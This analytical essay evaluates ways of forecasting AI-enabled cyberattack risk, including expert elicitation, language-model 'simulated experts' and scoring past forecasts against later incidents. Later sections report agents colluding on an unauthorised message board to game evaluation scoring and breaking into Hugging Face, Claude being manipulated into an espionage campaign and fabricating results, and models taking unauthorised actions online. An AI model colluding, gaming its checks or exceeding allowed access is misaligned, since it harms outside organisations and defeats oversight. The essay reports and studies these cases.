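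WASH-1400, a 1975 study of American reactors, used this kind of breakdown to estimate the chances of many sequences of failures. Critics attacked its numbers, but it found that small leaks and routine malfunctions contributed more to the risk than the giant pipe break that regulators had worried about. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with a routine malfunction and a valve that stuck open.

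Roger doubts, with good reason, that the comparison carries over to cyberattacks. Engineers can test how often a valve sticks, and valves don't adapt to upgrades as attackers do. SaferAI's calculation also assigns 0% of the added risk to any factor missing from its model. If AI adds risk mainly by drawing in new criminals, a calculation that covers only the phases will still attribute all the added risk to them.

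Roger still wants experts to explain their predictions, with rough calculations if they like, so that others can check them. Kryś said SaferAI would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to find out where its breakdown is unrealistic, but hadn't yet had the time or money to get both from experts. In practice, Roger and Kryś mostly disagree about which estimate should take priority when the two conflict.

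### One figure for cyberattacks and weapons

A large study of AI risks shows that direct estimates can cover many risks while explaining little about them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, conducted between September and November 2025. The experts judged 24 risks, from discrimination to loss of control over AI, but rated severity only for the risks they knew about. For each of those, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparably bad, such as the global collapse of democracy.

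Cyberattacks shared a category with the development and use of weapons. On average, the 84 experts who rated this category gave a 21% chance that AI would cause catastrophic harm in this way by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as before. With practical, cost-effective countermeasures, the average fell to 12%. When all 272 experts named their top three concerns, they chose this category most often.

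This approach is reasonable for ranking 24 risks. The questionnaire was already long, and Saeri and colleagues explain that splitting the risks further would have overburdened the panel. But the 21% is of little use for judging cyberattacks alone, because it covers everything from a government's autonomous weapons to one person misusing an ordinary AI tool. Some experts may have been thinking mainly of biological weapons, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different paths to the same level of harm.

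One panellist's written comment shows how differently experts could interpret the question. The panellist argued that cyberattacks involving AI already do far more damage than the catastrophic level, which they gave as $20 billion a year. The level in the questionnaire was $100 billion, so the panellist had apparently spread that amount over the five years and was adding up the damage from many attacks. On that reading, a catastrophe is close to certain. Another expert could easily have pictured one enormous attack and given it a 2% chance. If 15 experts had said 100% and the other 69 had said 4%, the average would also have been 21%.

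This supports Kryś's worry about hidden scenarios, since the confusion evidently remained after panellists had seen each other's reasons over several rounds. But the same comment also supports Roger. The panellist went on to consider what happens when defenders have AI too, and concluded that huge attacks would still succeed but societies could learn to detect them and rebuild. SaferAI's formula has no way to include that reasoning.

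The fall from 21% to 12% is also hard to interpret. The experts may know of good countermeasures, or the estimate may have dropped because a high number has more room to fall, as Saeri and colleagues point out. They deliberately kept the description of the countermeasures short, so one expert may have imagined better passwords and another strict limits on who can use powerful AI. A government couldn't use the nine-point difference to choose between those two measures.

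Three or four questions would also have removed much of this ambiguity, without asking about every phase and multiplying a long chain of probabilities. One would cover cyberattacks without other weapons, another would specify either a single attack or a yearly total, and perhaps criminals and states would each have their own question.

### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to have randomly assigned cybersecurity experts to answer either phase-by-phase or direct questions about the same AI risk and then checked which group was more accurate. *Scalable Delphi* compares human experts with language models, but both groups answered narrow questions.

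Halstead and Righetti's study of worms comes closest to comparing the two methods, because it collected both kinds of estimate. The median direct estimate of expected annual damage rose by $52 billion among the experts and $23 billion among the superforecasters, far more than the $1 billion to $10 billion that the researchers' model implied. We can't tell from this gap which method is better, because the model leaves out every worm after the first each year and nobody knows the true increase.

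A proper test needs questions whose answers can be checked. Companies regularly hire professionals to attack their networks, and the firms that run these exercises know how many attempts reached the goal. Researchers could describe a set of past exercises to two groups of experts, ask one group for the overall success rate and the other for the chance of success at each phase, and compare the errors. They could then repeat the test with exercises in which the attackers used AI. This would show whether multiplying the phase estimates gives a more accurate success rate than asking for it directly. It wouldn't cover the number of criminals or how they react to higher profits, which is where Roger expects the breakdown to do worst.

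Until then, an assessor can ask the same experts for both estimates. In a 1991 study that MacGregor and Armstrong describe, people who had estimated a quantity in two ways usually settled on a number in between. If a phase-by-phase estimate is $200 million and a direct one is $2 billion, settling on a number in between hides the reason they differ, which is the most useful information. The assessor should have the experts explain the gap before anyone revises a number.

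## Language models in place of experts

Finding enough experts is already hard, and asking them for both a phase-by-phase estimate and a direct one adds to their work. Every phase that SaferAI adds to a scenario requires five more estimates from each expert in each round, one per level of AI capability. Tying a phase to two benchmarks instead of one would require 25, because each of the five levels on one benchmark could occur with any of the five on the other. The nine scenarios together require thousands of estimates.

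*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists. Participants thought that meaningful estimates require experts who know both AI and the field under attack, and that such people are rare. Because of this shortage, SaferAI used a language model for eight of its scenarios.

### One model, five job descriptions

SaferAI wrote five *personas*, short descriptions of imaginary cybersecurity experts, and gave each to a separate copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. *Scalable Delphi*, which adapted these personas, lists a defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

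The prompt supplied the baseline and a benchmark task, and split each estimate into steps. The model first analyzed what solving the task would involve and how hard each part was, then what an AI with that ability could do for an attacker. It made an initial estimate, examined what the estimate's range implied, and gave a final answer. One human specialist checked all the results for implausible values.

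SaferAI calls this a simulated Delphi study, but it had only one round, so the personas never saw each other's answers. The researchers had tried a second round and found it made little difference to the quality of the estimates.

To check the method, Murray and colleagues also ran it on the ransomware scenario that the human panel had estimated. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of passing a phase were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. The estimates would tend to be close anyway, because both groups started from the same baseline and a chance can't exceed 100%. The comparison should have included an estimator that just repeats the baseline. If the humans raised a 65% baseline to 70%, for example, that estimator would be only 7% too low.

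For quantities, such as the number of gangs, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower than the humans'. These gaps multiply, so if the estimates for the number of gangs and the attempts per gang are both 70% lower, the estimate of annual damage is 11 times lower. The humans' estimate of how much AI raises total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one.

The personas also disagreed with each other less than the human experts did. The human experts became much less certain about extreme losses as the imagined AI became more capable, but the personas did not.

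Some simulated estimates even fell as the AI improved, even though the prompt specified that the better AI could do everything the weaker one could. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have reacted to how relevant each task looked, or that their ranking of the tasks was wrong. The humans saw all five tasks together, which may have led them to keep their answers in order. *Scalable Delphi* offers some support for this last explanation, because its simulated experts could see their earlier answers and their estimates rose with every harder task.

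### When AI seemed to lower the risk

The table shows what the simulated experts' estimates implied for attackers with the best AI of late 2025.

| Scenario | Expected annual harm | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur invoice fraud | Rose the most | AI helps write personal emails and research victims |
| Data theft with bought logins | Rose | More attacks, but each less likely to succeed |
| Selling access gained by phishing | Rose | At least one risk factor fell |
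| Denial-of-service attacks | Rose | At least one risk factor fell |
| Ransomware against large firms | Fell | Lower ransom payments |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Rose | Successful attacks rose more than at large sites |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Rose | Little help with sophisticated exploits yet |
| State espionage | Fell | All four main risk factors fell |

The model's written reasons for the falls include "operational friction", meaning that an AI tool might mislead its users or slow them down. This can happen, but a skilled group can stop using such a tool. The model's output for espionage included a partial version of this point. Friction might explain an effect close to zero, but it is unlikely to explain a lasting fall in every factor.

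The rest of the explanation is statistical. Murray and colleagues found that the model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. For quantities, they use a distribution with this average:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline damage from an attack is most likely $1 million but could be anything from $0.2 million to $10 million. The average is about $2.4 million. The model then estimates that AI raises the most likely damage to $1.2 million, with a range from $0.6 million to $2.4 million. The average falls by 45% to $1.3 million, even though the most likely damage has risen, because the new range excludes the rare losses above $2.4 million.

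Murray and colleagues don't report how much of each fall came from the ranges and how much from friction. They could find out by having the model estimate the baseline too and comparing its two estimates. Until someone does this, the two falls are poor evidence that AI hinders spies or large ransomware operations.

Mixing estimates from humans and language models may also distort comparisons between scenarios. SaferAI modelled ransomware against small and large firms to see whether AI helps gangs take on bigger victims. The estimated number of gangs attacking small firms rose, while the number attacking large ones barely changed. If the small-firm figures came from the human panel, as the description of the method suggests, the difference could just reflect the language model's lower estimates of quantities.

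SaferAI checked the simulation in one case and then relied on it in others. Hullman and Broska (2026), who study simulating human research participants with AI, call this "validate-then-simulate" and class it as a heuristic. They find little consensus on what would show that simulated answers are valid. The weakness is clear here because the strangest results concern state espionage, where SaferAI had no human estimates for comparison.

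### Predicting scores that someone has hidden

In *Scalable Delphi* (February 2026), Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz tried to test simulated experts more thoroughly, using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 with five personas each. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's cyber study, so the two projects aren't fully independent.

Nobody knows the true chance that a gang passes a phase, so Lorenz and Fritz tested whether the models could estimate something known, the scores of various AI systems on three security benchmarks. They hid one score, showed the model the others with descriptions of the systems, and asked it to estimate the missing one. Two of the benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, were the pair SaferAI used. In the third, CyberGym, an AI has to produce working demonstrations of 1,507 software flaws.

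The correlations between predicted and real scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.95, where 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. On BountyBench, a simple average for each type of task already reached 0.79. On the other two benchmarks, the baseline was the average of all the remaining scores. Beating that baseline proves nothing, because leaving out a high score lowers the average of the rest, so its correlation with the real scores is always exactly −1. A fairer baseline would have predicted each score from the system's release date or its results on other tests.

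The researchers then removed information to see whether the predictions got worse, as they should if the models were using it. With all names and descriptions removed, the correlation on Cybench dropped to around zero or below. It fell from above 0.94 to between 0.5 and 0.7 on CyberGym, but only from above 0.92 to about 0.82 on BountyBench.

This is good evidence that the models used the descriptions, though not that they always used them well. In one rationale, printed as an example of informed reasoning, a model estimated GPT-4o's Cybench score at about 30% because GPT-4o is "clearly stronger" than o3-mini, another OpenAI model, which scored 22.5%. GPT-4o actually scored 12.5%, according to SaferAI's report.

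The last test repeated SaferAI's pilot from March 2025, in which two human panels estimated the chance that attackers with AI would succeed in developing malware. The panels differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from Panel A by only 5.0 points, and Lorenz and Fritz report that it was closer to a human panel than the two panels were to each other. But given the gap between the panels, GPT-5.1 must have differed from Panel B by at least 11.6 points on average. Opus 4.1 differed from Panel A by 12.8 points and was generally higher, while Panel B was generally lower than Panel A, so Opus must have been much further from Panel B. Because the panels disagreed this much, a model could agree with one of them and still be badly wrong.

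Human experts can also be wrong together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most of the experts it surveyed expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. SaferAI's questions partly avoid this problem by stating what the AI can do.

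### From a benchmark score to an attack phase

Lorenz and Fritz treat the ability to predict benchmark scores as a necessary condition for estimating risk. They would rule out a model that failed at this, but they don't claim that passing proves a model can estimate risk.

The two tasks are very different. A language model predicting a missing benchmark score can use closely related scores, such as that of last year's version of the same system. To estimate how often a ransomware gang with a better AI would gain administrator rights, the model has a baseline and a description but no data on similar gangs with similar AIs. The answer also depends on what defenders do, which no benchmark score reflects.

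A later version of the paper tests whether the models had memorised the Cybench results by asking them for each system's score without showing any others. Without these neighbours, the average error rose from 4.5 to 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9 to 13.4 for Opus 4.1. This suggests that the models had not memorised the results, but it also raises doubts about risk estimates, which have to be made without neighbours.

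### The ransomware questions, asked again

The later version, from 2026, also asked both models SaferAI's ransomware questions and compared their answers with those of the nine human experts. These are the median final estimates for an AI that can solve the hardest Cybench task. The last row is the product of the two above it.

| Quantity | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
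| Gangs | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts per year in total | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

SaferAI had found that its simulated experts were more cautious than humans when estimating quantities. GPT-5.1 fits that description, but Opus 4.1 predicted 13 times as many attacks as the humans did and 19 times as many as GPT-5.1. An assessor who used only one of these models would not have seen how much the estimate depended on the choice of model.

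Reading the models' reasons wouldn't have helped. The human and simulated panels mentioned the same limits on the number of gangs, including police action and the capacity of ransomware operators, about equally often. The researchers had another model sort 1,862 human and simulated rationales by kind of reasoning. After accounting for the panel and the question, the kind of reasoning explained only another 1.8% of the variation in the estimates. The simulated rationales named technical and practical limits far more often than the human ones did, so they can look more careful without being a better guide to the estimate.

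Personas made much less difference than the choice of model. When the researchers replaced all five personas in the malware test with identical superforecasters, the average estimates moved by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. The two models differed by at least 7.8 points. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert answering five times than to a panel of five experts. Jackson and colleagues similarly give research comparing models priority over research comparing prompts.

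The question about ransoms shows how such a panel can agree on the wrong answer. SaferAI's worksheet gave an average ransom of $550,000 among firms that pay. SaferAI wanted an estimate of that average when attackers use AI, but the wording seemed to refer to the baseline average of $165,000, which includes victims who pay nothing. The human panel started from $550,000, while four of the five personas on each model started from about $165,000. When the researchers clarified the wording, every persona started within 6% of $550,000.

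Discussion made the error worse. The one Opus persona that had interpreted the question as intended first estimated $575,000, then cut its estimate to $275,000 after seeing a summary that described one expert as notably higher than the rest. Its counterpart on GPT-5.1 kept its estimate and correctly guessed that the others had factored the chance of payment into theirs.

This may also cast doubt on SaferAI's own comparison. $165,000 is exactly 70% below $550,000, which matches the largest gap SaferAI reported between simulated and human estimates of quantities. SaferAI used a different Claude model, so the match could be a coincidence, but some of the apparent caution may have come from misreading a question.

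### Cheap panels and their uses

Repeating the ransomware study cost about $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Opus 4.1, and took 11 minutes with each model. The human panel cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. Even at the Opus 4.1 price, all nine scenarios would cost less than $700.

At that price, an assessor can run checks that would exhaust a human panel, such as asking every question in three wordings or removing one piece of evidence at a time to see which pieces matter. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a 2019 expert study of melting ice sheets, and the simulated estimates of sea-level rise fell by about 20% when they added measurements made since. They don't claim that 20% is the right adjustment. For AI cyber risk, a model that anyone can update in an afternoon is useful because AI improves every few months.

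Simulated experts may be most useful for testing the questionnaire. The ransom question confused the models for a reason that could also have confused people, and finding this out cost less than $100. An assessor could fix such questions first and save the human experts for the estimates that vary most between models, such as the number of gangs.

Using the simulated numbers as the final answer is harder to defend. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between people with separate careers. That text includes security firms' reports, which favor novel attacks. It now also includes SaferAI's published estimates, so a newer model may match the human panel because the panel's answers were in its training data.

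Jackson and colleagues raise a further concern, that the model making the estimates is the same kind of system as the AI being assessed. SaferAI's study, for example, based the Cybench level for late-2025 AI on Claude Sonnet 4.5's score, and used the same model to estimate how dangerous an AI at that level would be. Nothing suggests that the model distorted its answers. But a more capable model might recognise that it was taking part in a risk assessment, and its answers could then be biased in ways that are hard to detect when nobody knows the true values. Using models from several developers would help if only one model were biased, but not if training had given them all the same bias.

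Policymakers may also trust a human panel more, even where a model forecasts equally well. Jackson and colleagues therefore favour combining automated estimates with human oversight. The oversight has to involve more than the check for implausible values that SaferAI's specialist carried out, because a ransom of $165,000 is plausible and would pass that check even if it were wrong.

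## Phase-by-phase forecasts compared with later events

Nobody can yet check most of SaferAI's estimates, whether people or language models made them. Older forecasts are easier to judge because some of the periods they covered have passed. Between 2021 and 2025, a group of academics, the UK government and Google DeepMind each published a view of which attack phases AI would help with.

### A panel from 2021

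In *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations* (2021), Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues searched the research literature for ways AI could help with each ATT&CK tactic and found 33. They then asked 22 experts 204 questions, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Half of the experts were from universities and half from companies and government.

For each use of AI, the experts gave ratings from 1 to 7 for the benefit to the attacker (*P*), how achievable it was (*A*), how easily a defender could defeat it (*D*) and how much harm it would do (*H*). The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combined them:

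threat = *H* × ½(*P* + *A*) ÷ *D*

A use of AI rated 0.8 for harm, 0.8 for benefit, 0.6 for achievability and 0.5 for defeatability scores 1.12. Mirsky and colleagues call any score above 1 a significant threat. That threshold is arbitrary, because the formula divides how attractive an attack is by how easy it is to stop, and those two ratings have no common unit. The order of the scores is more informative than whether a score exceeds 1.

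Impersonation, for example by phone in a colleague's cloned voice, came first among the 32 uses in the published ranking. Spear phishing (deceptive messages written for a particular victim) came second and the theft of AI models third. Finding software flaws came only 12th, and choosing which machine to attack next inside a network came 26th.

The experts also rated each of the 14 tactics from −3 to +3 on whether AI would help an attacker more than conventional methods. They saw the largest benefit in the first three: Reconnaissance, Resource Development and Initial Access. Mirsky and colleagues suggested that this was because attackers at the time had to train an AI for each task, which they could do safely on their own systems but not inside an unfamiliar network. Moving a large model into the network could also set off alarms. They therefore expected AI incidents to increase over the next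 few years "only at the front and back" of attacks, and didn't expect AI to be able to navigate an organisation's network on its own in the near future.

This reasoning suited the AI of 2021, but it stopped applying once attackers could use a general language model, already trained by a company, to send commands from outside the network. By July 2025, academic prototypes had gained administrator rights and moved between machines, according to *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025).

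Mirsky and colleagues calculated a margin of error of about 20% for their panel. That figure assumes a random sample, but several participants worked at the same institutions as the researchers. It also measures only how well the 22 experts represent all experts, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the whole field is wrong about the future.

### Two assessments from the UK government

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024. It presents a forecast for the following two years in a table that groups attackers by skill. The ratings run from "minimal uplift" through "moderate uplift" and "uplift" to "significant uplift".

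| Activity | Most capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers for hire, criminals and activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
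| Lateral movement | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

Sorting attackers by skill improves on the 2021 survey, since the same assistance can help a novice a lot and a spy agency not at all. But NCSC didn't define a unit of uplift. "Significant" could mean twice as many victims or half the work, so no later evidence could prove that "moderate" would have been more accurate. The table also mixes two scales, because one cell, "realistic possibility of uplift", describes how likely the uplift is, while the others describe how large it is.

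NCSC is more careful about likelihood. It uses fixed phrases, such as "unlikely" and "almost certainly", that each stand for a range of probabilities. In 2024 it said AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks. It also assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", such as a system that surpasses people in most intellectual tasks. It gave no test for whether that assumption had failed, so anyone defending a wrong forecast could say that a breakthrough had occurred.

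*Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) has no such table and no forecast for lateral movement. NCSC thought it "highly likely" that the most significant development would be AI that helps people find and exploit software flaws. It considered advanced attacks automated from start to finish "unlikely to 2027" and wrote that skilled attackers would need to stay involved. "To 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year, a twelve-month difference in a forecast of about two years.

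Two months before that assessment, Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mainly increased attackers' speed and scale and did not give them breakthrough capabilities. They were describing the models of early 2025, so later events show how long the description stayed accurate but can't show that it was wrong at the time.

### A spying campaign with few people

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most detailed account of a real attack that used AI in most phases. In September 2025, 20 months into NCSC's two-year forecast, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude model to target about 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

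Human operators chose the targets and persuaded Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of legitimate security firms. Claude then studied the targets, looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploits, collected logins, moved through the networks and sorted the stolen data. The operators approved the use of an exploit, the use of stolen logins to go further into the networks, and the final choice of data to take.

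Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but doesn't say what unit it used to measure that work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the result. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. The operator's share of the time was at most about 14% in either case. The estimate also appears to leave out building the software that divided the attack into tasks for Claude.

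The phases that Claude carried out largely by itself included lateral movement, where NCSC had expected AI to help least. This saved the group hours of skilled work, which counts as uplift under any definition that includes the effort an attack takes. NCSC could still argue that the group's chance of success may hardly have changed, because a well-resourced state group can do lateral movement without AI.

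NCSC's forecast was more accurate for exfiltration. It judged that AI would highly likely help attackers identify the most valuable data, and Anthropic saw the most extensive autonomy in this task. The campaign also fits the description by Rodriguez and colleagues. The group used mostly free, well-known tools, and the new element was Claude running them against many targets at once, at several operations per second. Claude sometimes invented results, such as logins that didn't work, so the operators lost some of that speed checking everything it reported.

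### How far models get in a simulated network

Testers who run an AI on a simulated network see every attempt, so they can measure how often it fails at a given point in an attack. We can't work this out from Anthropic's account. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated network called The Last Ones, with a 32-step attack that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing data from a protected database, which requires steps including reconnaissance, exploitation, the theft of logins and lateral movement.

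In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete run. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. The averages imply that Mythos Preview's seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18 steps, so even these usually got well past the early steps.

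A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network and never finished, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

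No person helped with the individual steps in these tests, but AISI made the task easier in other ways. The models started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the models were not penalized for actions that would normally trigger an alarm. Because the models already had access, the tests cover the middle of an attack, where the forecasters expected little from AI, and leave out phishing, where they expected a lot. The tests also took place a few months after the period covered by NCSC's 2024 table, so they are not evidence against its forecasts.

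AISI's other measurements show why a two-year forecast is difficult. AISI estimates the length of cyber task, in expert working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which would mean growth by a factor of 8 over two years. In February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which would mean a factor of about 34. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. A forecaster who fills in a cell for "the next two years" has to average over very different AI systems, whereas SaferAI's experts at least knew which tasks the imagined AI could do.

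### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the case over six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

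About 1,200 agents in separate test environments shared information on an unauthorised message board. According to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, about 700 of them worked on the attack, which lasted several days. Greenblatt, summarising the investigation, adds that the agents had been trying to make the test's scoring system accept cheated answers.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that no person approved the steps, because OpenAI didn't know the attack was happening. People still provided a great deal, including the computing power for more than a thousand agents. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so few attackers could have had anything like it.

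Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of outside organisations, and in September the company added a fourth. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected them to the internet. The models needed no human approval to enter the organisations' systems, although people had set them a hacking task and switched off the safeguards that customers get.

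Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these cases from one that AISI reported in August. AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

These incidents are stronger evidence than the simulated networks in that they involved real systems whose owners had not prepared them for a test. But the four break-ins were accidental, and nobody chose the targets to be representative. That makes them weaker evidence for generalizing to other targets, and an assessor can't infer from them how a model would do against a well-defended bank.

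### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast | Phase | Published | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirsky and colleagues: AI incidents increase only at the start and end of attacks | All | June 2021 | Too vague to score: "the next few years" has no end date. AI was working in the middle phases by September 2025 |
| NCSC: significant uplift for novices | Social engineering | January 2024 | Too vague to score: no unit |
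| NCSC: minimal uplift for states | Lateral movement | January 2024 | Wrong for at least one group, if saved labour counts |
| NCSC: AI helps attackers pick out valuable data | Exfiltration | January 2024 | Right in at least one campaign |
| NCSC: AI increases the volume and impact of attacks | All | January 2024 | Too vague to score: nobody can isolate AI's share |
| Rodriguez and colleagues: mainly speed and scale | All | March 2025 | Too vague to score: no definition of a breakthrough |
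| NCSC: the biggest development is in finding and exploiting flaws | Exploitation | May 2025 | Right so far |
| NCSC: fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely | All | May 2025 | Arguably happened during a test. People supervised the attackers' campaigns described here |

NCSC's forecast about software flaws is the most impressive. It came eleven months before Anthropic's partners began finding flaws with Mythos Preview. NCSC also expected more attacks on flaws that already had a fix, which fits the rise in Google's count for 2026.

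*Risk facing UK widely underestimated, cyber chief to warn* reports that the NCSC's incident team handled 430 incidents in a year, up from 371. This 16% increase is consistent with the forecast about the volume of attacks, but it is weak evidence for the forecast because almost any increase would have been consistent with it, and AI may not have contributed to this one.

Whether NCSC was wrong about full automation depends on whether the attack on Hugging Face counts. That attack ran for days without human direction, but NCSC was writing about people who attack on purpose. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. If "unlikely" means about 30%, NCSC scores 0.49 if the attack counts and 0.09 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so NCSC did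 better than someone with no opinion only if the attack doesn't count. Even a score of 0.49 wouldn't prove poor judgment, because about three in ten events with a 30% chance should happen.

NCSC's expectation that AI hacking tools would spread also looks right. In 2025, models that anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on AISI's cyber tests, and the gap later narrowed. The free hacking kit that the FBI warned about is further evidence. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) goes further than NCSC's 2024 table, in which AI gave novices no help with lateral movement. But it too recommends that future tests include active defenders, so its result may not carry over to well-guarded networks.

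Most of the successful forecasts extended what attackers were already doing. NCSC wrote in 2024 that attackers already used AI for reconnaissance, phishing and coding, and predicted that this use would grow. Someone who assumed only that current uses would grow might have done about as well. The forecasters did worst on the middle phases of an attack, where AI had not yet been useful and where an assessor who wants early warning most needs good judgment.

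### What published incidents leave out

A single incident can show that AI is able to do something, but not how much it usually helps attackers. Few of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity had used AI for lateral movement. NCSC's forecast of "minimal uplift" may therefore have been fair for the typical attacker, even though it was wrong about the most striking case.

The published cases include only those that companies detected and chose to describe. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted. Published cases therefore leave out attackers who avoided detection or ran a model on their own computers. They also leave out most attempts in which the AI was useless, because companies rarely report those.

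A company can miss an incident when it searches its own records. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic overlooked the fourth incident when it first searched 141,000 test transcripts. It then extended the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others. This suggests that Anthropic had few such accidents, but developers that have not searched may have had more.

### The work between the phases

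NCSC's table has a row for each of five activities but none for moving from one to the next. In an ordinary intrusion, someone has to read the results of a scan, decide which weakness to try, remember which login worked on which machine, and change the plan when something fails. This work doesn't belong to any single phase, so an expert who answers questions about each phase separately may never consider it.

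Linking tasks used to be a weakness of AI. *CyScenarioBench*, from the AI testing company Irregular, describes models that did well on separate tasks but failed when they had to put the tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk. The example suggests the opposite, since a test that misses such failures makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Single-task tests would underestimate the risk only later, if models learn to link tasks and assessors have not been measuring that ability.

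That now seems to have happened. Irregular writes in *Introducing SOLVE+* that models can chain single tasks into full operations, and cites a swarm of agents that kept up an intrusion for several days, apparently the Hugging Face case. In the 2025 spying campaign, by contrast, the attackers' own software tracked progress and moved Claude from phase to phase. Anthropic found that this software was the group's main technical achievement, and that it connected existing tools rather than creating new ones.

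Small improvements in reliability matter much more over a long chain of steps than in any one phase. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish 30% of the time, and a 98.4% chance to finish 60% of the time. An expert asked about one step would probably dismiss a gain of about two percentage points, but it doubles the number of completed attacks. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model can often retry, but the same effect applies whenever one unrecovered mistake ends the attempt.

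Linking phases also reduces how much attention an operation needs from people. Across Anthropic's two examples, Claude did 3 to 10 hours of work, and the operator needed 7 to 30 minutes to approve it. If approval were the operator's only job, one person could supervise at least 16 such pairs of operations in an eight-hour day. Without the AI, the same person might not finish one pair in that time. This could be true even if Claude were no better than a skilled hacker at any phase. An expert could then correctly report that AI doesn't raise the chance of success at any phase, and still miss a large increase in the number of attacks.

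SaferAI's model can account for this increase because it includes a separate estimate of how many attacks a gang attempts in a year. But experts have to think of linking themselves when they make that estimate, because a list of phases doesn't remind them to. NCSC came closer in 2025, when it considered the whole attack and asked whether people would still be needed. A more precise question would be how many minutes of human attention one complete intrusion takes. That number would have started to fall before any attack could be called fully automated, and it would mean the same thing for a spy agency as for a ransomware gang.
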